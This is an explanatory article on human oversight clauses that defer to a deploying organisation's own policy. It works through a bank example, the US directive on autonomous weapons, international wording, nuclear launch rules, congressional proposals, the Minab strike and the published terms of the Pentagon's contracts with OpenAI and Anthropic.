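# Human oversight clauses that defer to the deploying organisation's own policy

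## What is an oversight clause that defers to the deployer's own policy?

A human oversight clause is a term in a contract, a law or an internal directive that requires a person to approve, check or stand ready to stop what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Some clauses specify what must happen, for example that two qualified people must confirm a face-recognition match before anyone acts on it. Others require a person to act only where the organisation using the system has decided that a person should. That organisation, which may be a bank, a hospital or a defence ministry, then writes the rule it has to follow and can often change it. These deferring clauses appear in weapons policy, AI companies' contracts with governments, medicine, financial regulation and general AI law.

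An oversight clause that defers to the deployer's own policy requires only as much human oversight as that policy does. A lender that promises human approval "where our policy requires it" may have a strict policy, a lax one or none at all, and the wording of the promise is the same in each case.

### Who oversees what, and when

The developer is the organisation that built the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official web edition of the Act's definitions, calls the developer the "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal non-professional use. A bank that builds a credit model and uses it on its own customers is both developer and deployer.

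Human oversight is a person's power and duty to approve, check, change or stop what an AI system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that the person intervenes when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. These are three different grounds for deciding that a case needs a human, and the deployer may have set the established criteria itself. Gaube and colleagues also insist that oversight has to be set up deliberately. Someone must give particular people the role, train them and find them a place in the organisation, and a clause is one way to make an organisation do that.

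Approval happens before a decision is acted on, as when a loan officer signs off a refusal before the bank sends it. Supervision happens while the system is running, and the supervisor can halt it or overrule a single output. Review happens afterwards, as when an auditor goes through last month's decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Review comes too late for that, though it may do more for people affected by later decisions. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a designer who watches a system drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it.

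It is practical to read "oversight" in these clauses broadly enough to include approval, because a great many of them are about approval. Some writers would exclude it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles, draws a real distinction between a human in the loop, who is a necessary link in each decision, and a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene but isn't needed every time. It uses "oversight" only for the human on the loop.

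### Six parts of an oversight clause

Even a short oversight clause has to settle six matters. If the drafter omits one, the deployer usually decides it.

The trigger defines the cases in which a human must act, such as every refusal, every loan above some sum, or every strike on a target. The rest of the clause applies only to those cases. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks for meaningful human review of AI decisions "where appropriate", which leaves the organisation reading it to set the trigger, at least in the first instance.

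The standard sets what the human must do for the oversight to count. A deployer can write its own, as the State of Oregon did in *Human in the loop documentation* (2026). Oregon's agencies meet the human review requirement when a responsible individual confirms that an AI output is factually correct and appropriate for use, and that they will stand behind it. If a clause has no standard, a person who approves everything unread still complies. The EDPS reports that police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but they frequently followed the score.

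The deployer chooses the reviewer, the person who carries out the oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign this role to people with the necessary skills and competence. The ICO wants reviewers to have knowledge, experience, authority and independence, but a deployer can easily appoint someone who has the knowledge and lacks the authority. When the UK exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but by the EDPS's account the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, ask their own users for approval as they go, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, so the person reviewing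 an action may be the one who wanted it done.

An exception exempts a class of cases from a rule in advance, while a waiver permits a departure from the rule in a particular case. For both, it matters who grants them. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* is a useful model, although it concerns people and not AI. FINRA is the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, and the rule governs how those firms supervise their staff. It requires procedures that bar supervisors from supervising their own activities. A firm may depart from this bar if it determines that it cannot comply because of its size or the supervisor's position. It must document its reasons and how the arrangement otherwise meets the rule, but it does not need FINRA's prior consent.

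A deployer may also have the power to amend its policy. Brokerage firms write their own supervisory procedures, and FINRA requires each firm to amend them promptly when the law changes and "as changes occur in its supervisory system", meaning when the firm changes how it supervises. A deployer with this power over the trigger for human oversight has little need for waivers, because it can change the trigger instead.

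Finally, someone has to check that the oversight took place. FINRA's rule requires firms to inspect their own offices, some every year and others at least every three years, and to keep written reports. Inspectors may not belong to the office they inspect or report to anyone who does. Here too, a firm can determine that its size or business model makes this separation impossible, and write down why.

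Drafters can move these parts between the rule and the deployer, as they did with the AI Act. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a leaked early version required developers to specify organisational measures, and deployers to follow them, so that overseers could decline to use a system's output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission's published proposal instead stressed the "user's discretion in organising its own resources and activities" ("user" was the draft's word for deployer).

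### Three ways to defer

The plainest way for a clause to leave part of the oversight requirement to the deployer is to refer expressly to the deployer's policy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a contract term that does this. The term bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

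An express reference to another document can be static or dynamic. A static reference takes in the document as it stood on a given date, so later changes have no effect on the clause. A dynamic reference takes in the document as it stands whenever someone applies the clause. Kirkby (2013), in *Legislative Summary of Bill S-2*, a briefing for Canada's Parliament, also calls these "closed" and "ambulatory" references. Kirkby reports that a parliamentary committee objected to ambulatory references in regulations because whoever amends the outside document then determines the content of the regulation. The Canadian government disputed that this always amounts to handing over legislative power.

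Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985) now allows both kinds. But a regulator can generally refer to a document it wrote itself only for matters of detail, and only as the document stood on a particular date. There are exceptions, such as when the document is itself a regulation. The apparent reason, in Kirkby's reading, is that a regulator could otherwise put the substance of a regulation into a separate document and avoid the usual registration and publication. This worry is stronger for a deployer's policy, because the deployer both writes the policy and is under the obligation.

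Many references give no date. When a statute contains an undated reference, American courts have a convention of treating a reference to some general law as dynamic and a reference to a specific law as static (Hartnett, 2025, *Repairing the Reference Canon*). Hartnett thinks the distinction no longer makes sense and would read all references to other statutes and to the federal court rules as dynamic. Whether a judge would treat a company's in-house policy the same way is a separate question.

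A clause can also defer more vaguely, by using an undefined term. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association observed that the 2023 text, like its predecessor, does not clarify the phrase. The directive also sets more definite requirements for testing and senior approval. Article 14 of the AI Act, as reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), similarly requires the developer to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to do their work "as appropriate and proportionate".

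These two texts differ in who interprets them. A court or public authority can tell a company that its idea of "proportionate" is wrong. The Department of Defense wrote the word "appropriate", operates the weapons and is the first to decide what it means.

A law can also require the deployer to write its own procedures and follow them. Firms regulated by FINRA must "establish, maintain, and enforce" written supervisory procedures, so a firm that ignores its own procedures breaks FINRA's rule. The procedures must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law, which gives FINRA a standard to judge them by. The rule also dictates some of their content by requiring that a registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the necessary registration, review all transactions in the firm's securities business and document the review in writing.

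### From a fixed rule to pure discretion

At one end of the scale is an oversight floor, a minimum that another body sets and the deployer cannot lower. For example, Article 14(5) of the AI Act, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, forbids deployers of certain biometric identification systems to act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. At the other end, the deployer involves a human only when it chooses to.

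An invented bank can fill in the middle. Suppose it uses AI to make 10,000 credit decisions a month, and has to give some undertaking about human approval. It might be under any of these wordings, which run roughly from tightest to loosest:

| Wording | Who fixes the content | Can the bank lower it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A human must review every refusal" (in a law) | The legislature | No |
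| "Wherever our policy of 1 January requires it" | The bank, once | No, the date holds it in place |
| "The bank must write and follow procedures reasonably designed to catch wrong decisions" | The bank, subject to an outside test | Down to what the regulator accepts as reasonable |
| "Where appropriate" | The bank, until a court or regulator disagrees | Usually, for as long as nobody objects |
| "Wherever our policy requires it", read dynamically | The bank | Yes |
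| "Whenever the bank sees fit" | The bank, case by case | There is nothing to lower |

The order is not firm. "Where appropriate" can be a strict requirement if a demanding regulator reads it, but it has little force if no one outside the bank does. A policy fixed at a particular date may also have been weak on that date.

Say the bank promises human approval "wherever our policy requires it". The policy covers loans above $20,000, which makes 1,500 cases a month, and a loan officer approves each of them. The bank then changes the policy to cover only loans above $100,000, which leaves 60 cases a month for a loan officer to approve. The bank has kept its promise both times, so an auditor who compares the approvals with the policy will find full compliance before and after the change, even though humans now approve 96% fewer decisions.

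A rule that a human must review every refusal doesn't depend on the bank's policy. If the bank refuses 30% of applications, humans must review 3,000 cases a month, and more if the AI starts refusing more people. The rule also covers the person who was refused $5,000, whom neither version of the policy covered. At ten minutes a case, the reviews take 500 hours a month, compared with 10 hours under the $100,000 policy.

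Even so, this rule specifies only what triggers a review. The bank might record offers of smaller loans as approvals, which would reduce the number of refusals counted. The rule also sets no standard for the review itself, so a reviewer could spend twenty seconds on each case and finish all 3,000 in under seventeen hours.

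## What human judgment do military rules on autonomous weapons require?

Military rules on autonomous weapons generally require that people be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, but let the armed forces decide how much judgment is enough. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It binds the whole Department, including the armed services that buy weapons and the combatant commands that use them, but does not require anyone to approve each attack.

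### When a human has to act

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that homes in on a formation the operator selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

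Neither definition requires anyone to approve individual engagements. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition one whose target a person chooses, and an autonomous weapon does not need anyone to choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it ruled out no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a Department official defended the directive by saying that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", although the directive does not require this.

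A weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This fallback is the nearest thing to a trigger for human input during an attack. Since the commander sets the limits, the commander also determines how often the fallback applies.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. On a natural reading, the last exclusion covers software that only recommends targets to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary bomb. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into many more military settings, not full autonomy. If that is right, much of the current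 risk lies in uses the directive does not cover. The directive's definitions are also in dispute. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating them while keeping their basic design.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon that allows this judgment meets the requirement even if nobody exercises the judgment when the weapon is used. The people who authorise or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

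The US government described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" in a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, and rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Service reads judgment as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

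Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol ten kilometres of coast for two hours and attack any missile launcher it finds. The commander has chosen the place, time, kind of target and reason, while the drone's software determines which objects are launchers and when to fire. This could well be an appropriate level of human judgment over an empty coast, but it would be harder to defend over a coast road full of lorries. The directive offers no test that separates the two cases, and the commander and the Department's lawyers are the first to decide whether the level is appropriate.

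The requirements around this phrase are more definite. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls readily, see what state it is in, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate it. The services must certify that operators are trained. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who takes countermeasures, and test it again after software changes. An inspector could check all of this. But testing can only show that a weapon does what its commanders intend, not how much they should decide for themselves. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves the Department to decide what is acceptable.

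### Who reviews the weapon, and which weapons escape review

The directive's strongest human check comes long before any attack. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest officer in the US military. The same officials must approve it again before troops get it for operational use, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

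At the first review, officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated these things. They must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and set up monitoring for changes in the environment that could make it fail. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials reviewed.

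These reviewers and the working group that advises them all work for the Department. The reviewers approve a type of weapon for a type of use, so a single approval may cover thousands of engagements.

Four classes of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets (objects, such as incoming missiles);
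- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The exemption depends on how a weapon is used, so a commander who wants to turn a missile-defence gun against people must first get senior approval. Exempt weapons are still subject to testing and to the general standard of appropriate judgment. It is less clear who decides that a weapon is exempt, but in practice the service developing it has to decide whether to submit it for review. Guidance must require the service to document any finding that no review is necessary, and the working group gives advice on request. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who is responsible for this decision.

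Any one of the four officials who carry out the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers only those reviews, so testing, legal review under other directives and the general standard still apply. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver can last or require a later review to replace the one waived.

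### The 2026 update and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Department can amend the directive at any time, and in June 2026 the President ordered it to. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. It calls for both "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

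The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Department issued an update, and the January 2023 text is the last version known to have been in force. Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the pace. In a letter to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how a new version would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations made by AI, and whether anyone had studied the risk that adversaries would deliberately provoke incidents. Horowitz, who had left government, told NOTUS that the prospect was less worrying because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That is a fair point about malfunctions, but it has less force when a weapon works as designed and the question is how much a person should have decided.

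On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want a nominee for commander by 7 January and want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, but the planners write in their memo that if Congress does not pass any, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

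The directive already applies to every combatant command, so it would bind this one as a user of weapons from its first day. The "service-like authorities" that the planners want, which include buying equipment, raise a harder issue. The directive makes the armed services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for submitting new weapons for senior review. A command that developed its own drones would need to be added to that list. It would then develop weapons, use them and make the first decision on whether they were exempt from review, though the same senior officials would still decide whether to approve any that were not exempt.

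### What Congress gets to see

For most of the time the directive has existed, outsiders could not tell whether the senior review had ever happened. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Almost two years later, DefenseScoop (2024) described the Pentagon as still "tight-lipped" about which systems it had reviewed.

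Congress has since imposed three reporting duties through the annual defence authorisation acts, which set defence policy. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces or summarises the provisions. Under AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), the secretary has 30 days to notify the defence committees of a change to the directive, describe it and give the reasons.

The second duty concerns particular weapons. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the secretary must send the committees a report every year until the end of 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that failed to win approval. The first report was due by 31 December 2025.

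Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 also speeds up the reporting of waivers. It requires written notice to the committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

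These are real gains for Congress. A deputy secretary who waives the review must now justify the waiver in writing to people outside the Department. But the committees are notified only after the waiver, and these provisions give them no power to block it. Even an unclassified notice to a committee is not necessarily public. In March 2026, almost three months after the first yearly report was due, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had any lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

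The lists also need not include a weapon that its developer classes as exempt, because it gets neither an approval nor a waiver. The duties on approvals and waivers extend to any successor to the directive, but if a successor narrowed the senior review, the secretary would have fewer waivers to report.

### How other governments and the Red Cross word it

Other military texts use phrases similar to those in the US directive. They include the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023; the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*; the draft that the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons circulated in 2025; and the position that the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted in 2021.

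| Text | What it asks for | Who decides what is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US directive | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Department of Defense |
| Political Declaration | Personnel who exercise "appropriate care" | Each state |
| UK policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | The UK government |
| UN chair's draft | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Each state at first, though other parties to a treaty could object |
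| Red Cross proposal | Bans on two kinds of weapon, and limits on the rest | The treaty, for the bans |

The Political Declaration is the loosest. It is not legally binding, and it has no body that could tell a state its care was inappropriate. That may help explain why 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

British policy gives slightly more guidance than the American directive. Under it, human involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or controlling it through settings chosen beforehand. This is broad enough to cover an operator who watches every shot and, on a generous reading, a commander who sends a drone to patrol a coast.

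The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2017. The group's mandate was to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Much of the argument has been about the words "judgment" and "control" in the chair's draft. The United States has long preferred "judgment", because "control" suggests that someone operates the weapon throughout. The draft used both words and put "context-appropriate" before them, which lets each state decide much of what they require. It also named practical measures, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an attack. The forum works by consensus, so any government can block a stricter text.

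The Red Cross proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

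A state could still dispute what "sufficiently" means, but it could hardly deny that a drone that selects and shoots soldiers targets people. The ban on anti-personnel weapons is therefore the only element in the five texts that sets a minimum level of human oversight. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in general, which the US government does not support.

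### Nuclear launch

Governments have been more willing to commit to human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly committed to maintaining human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three-country commitment is broader because it also covers the warning systems that alert leaders to an attack and the links that carry their orders, whereas the US-Chinese wording mentions only the decision itself.

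The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. That principle is not qualified by a word like "appropriate", so a person must act every time. But this is a statement of policy, and it carries no penalty.

Executive rules have been less durable. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, but the final version that November left it out. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security to accompany National Security Memorandum-25. The framework forbade agencies to remove the human from actions critical to the President's nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ended that ban by rescinding National Security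 Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". The 2026 memorandum also ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Either could restore the rule, but the episode shows how easily the executive can revoke even an absolute prohibition on its own conduct.

A firm rule is easier to write for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. Nuclear use is a single, unmistakable kind of act with one lawful decision-maker in the United States, so the drafter can define in a few words when the rule applies. Requiring human involvement in that act barely disrupts ordinary operations. A rule for every drone and interceptor has to cover far more varied cases.

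### Proposals in Congress

Several 2026 bills would move parts of the directive into statute. The broadest is the Senate's version of the next defence authorisation act. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share the details of its safety testing with Congress.

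O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had amended a defense bill with a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Two separate Senate bills date from the same month. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would add requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons to the military's permanent law, along with a policy on "maximizing autonomy".

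None of these was law in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the path to final passage as uncertain. The House committee's version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it was less specific and more deferential.

The Senate bill uses the directive's phrase and, according to NOTUS, does not spell out what the human judgment would look like. If it were enacted, the Department could no longer delete or amend the requirement, and Congress could ask whether a given operation had met it. But the Department would still be the first to say what was appropriate, so the standard would be almost unchanged. The incident reports might have more effect, since they would give outsiders cases to argue about.

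### The military case for flexibility

Missile defence is the clearest example of why armed forces resist a duty to approve every shot. If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming anti-ship missile 28 kilometres away, and the missile is travelling at 700 metres a second, the crew has 40 seconds to respond. If eight arrive together, an officer who had to approve each interception would have five seconds to see each track, understand it and decide, and the ship would probably be sunk. The directive's exemption for "time-critical or saturation attacks" describes this situation.

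Another argument is that jamming can cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator, which makes a weapon that needs the operator's permission useless. The Congressional Research Service lists operations with poor or no communications as a main reason to want autonomous weapons. It also quotes a claim from a March 2018 US paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Senior officials have added that the United States may be compelled to build such weapons if its competitors do. On the pace of change, Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy would be outdated within six months.

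Human supervision can also fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, although both batteries had human crews. Sceptics of oversight rules can take this as evidence that a nominal human check adds little when decisions must be made so quickly. Supporters can reply that it shows why the rules should specify training, time and information as well as a person's presence.

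These arguments are strong against a universal duty to approve each engagement, but weaker as a defence of "appropriate" as the only standard. The directive describes the missile-defence case precisely, as the use of a supervised weapon against materiel targets to defend a place from an attack too fast or too large for people to handle. The Red Cross's limits would allow much of the same activity, since incoming missiles are military objects and not people. A rule could require approval in general and list such exceptions. Jamming is the harder case, because an attacking drone that has lost its link may be far from anything it is defending, and a force that accepted a strict approval rule would sometimes have to call off the attack. There is little public evidence on how often this would happen.

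### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Early in the campaign a US strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to NOTUS, the school was recorded as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date.

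Press accounts citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies there is any evidence against its software. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

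The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know who approved the strike, whether the AI proposed the school as a target or only processed a file that already listed it, what the approving officer saw, or how long that officer spent on it. The rate of strikes doesn't show how long the review took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers work in parallel, and some targets will have been on file for years. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That could plausibly explain what went wrong in Minab, but the public evidence does not yet confirm it.

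The Department's assurance that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" may be true of this strike, whether an officer studied it for an hour before approving it or only glanced at it. If that officer chose the target and a conventional munition hit it, the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons would not have applied. In that case, the references to the directive in the AI companies' contracts would not have required anyone to check whether the building was still a military one.

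## What do the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies require?

The publicly known parts of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies let the military use the companies' models for anything lawful, and require human control mainly where the law or the military's own policy already does. Most of the text is secret. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published extracts from its agreement, and a court order describes the restrictions that Anthropic kept in its own. The wording of Google's contract comes from a press report.

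### The order to allow "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo ordering that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is what the Department of Defense now calls itself. Hegseth also wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a developer's list of things customers may not do with its model.

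An any-lawful-use term removes the supplier's list of prohibited uses and leaves the law as the only limit. The legal requirement for human oversight is weak because the main US rule on human judgment over conventional weapons is a Defense Department directive, not a statute.

The memo may weaken the directive too. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", which, read literally, include the Department's own directives. Hegseth did not mention the directive on autonomous weapons, which has its own waiver procedure, so the board may have no say over it. But he told the Department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, and the memo's view is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.)

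Civilian agencies may adopt a similar term. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed one. The agency's draft would also forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

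OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced a ban on Anthropic, and published the main terms the next day. Under these terms, the Department may use the AI "for all lawful purposes", but the use must comply with applicable law, operational requirements, and established protocols for safety and oversight. The condition about applicable law only repeats "lawful". The Department sets its own operational requirements, and the published terms don't identify the protocols.

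Under the next sentence, the Department may not have the AI "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" narrows this limit a good deal. A model that ranks forty possible targets for an officer, who then picks one, does not direct a weapon independently, even if the officer chooses in ten seconds. Software that only recommends targets therefore falls largely outside this limit, as it probably does outside the directive.

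The limit is narrower still because it applies only where human control is required. For nuclear weapons, federal law at least states a policy of requiring human action. For conventional weapons, the most obvious source of such a requirement is Directive 3000.09, but it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the US government has long distinguished judgment from control. A Department lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never "requires human control" of a conventional weapon, in which case the limit would apply to almost nothing. OpenAI presumably took the two words to mean roughly the same thing, but even on that reading, the limit applies only where the Department considers that a human must decide.

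Suppose the Department wants an OpenAI model to direct fifty armed drones. If Department policy requires an operator to approve each target, the contract bars the model from directing the drones alone. If the policy treats the commander's choice of area and time as enough human oversight, or if there is no policy on the matter, this sentence lets the model choose and attack every target. The law of war would still apply, as it would without the contract.

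The clause prohibits nothing unless a law, regulation or policy requires human control. Where one does, breaking that requirement would also put the Department in breach of contract, and OpenAI could complain and eventually terminate the contract. This is useful, but it restricts the Department much less than a ban on using the model in autonomous weapons would.

Likewise, the AI may not take over other "high-stakes decisions" where a law, regulation or Department policy requires a person to approve them. OpenAI describes its own red line more broadly, as no use for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. A system that scored people's loyalty could cross that red line and still comply with this part of the contract if no rule required a human to approve the scores.

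The contract's final sentence on weapons requires rigorous testing "per" the directive, which already requires the Department to do that testing. The sentence cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which matters mostly for whether the contract locks in current policy. OpenAI says it does, but many lawyers doubt this.

On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced extra language under which the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman objects that "intentionally" may leave out information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. She also thinks the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", let the government decide what the sentence means. Still, the sentence names a forbidden use and applies whether or not Department policy also forbids it. The published additions include nothing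 comparable for weapons.

### What Anthropic wanted, and what the Pentagon offered

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

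A prohibition of this kind does not change when Department policy does. If the Department decided that no weapon needed a human operator, the contract would still forbid using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare. Its weakness is that the public record does not define "lethal autonomous warfare", so it is unclear whether the term covers a drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off.

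Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders raised the idea of a waiver at a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, the Department would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

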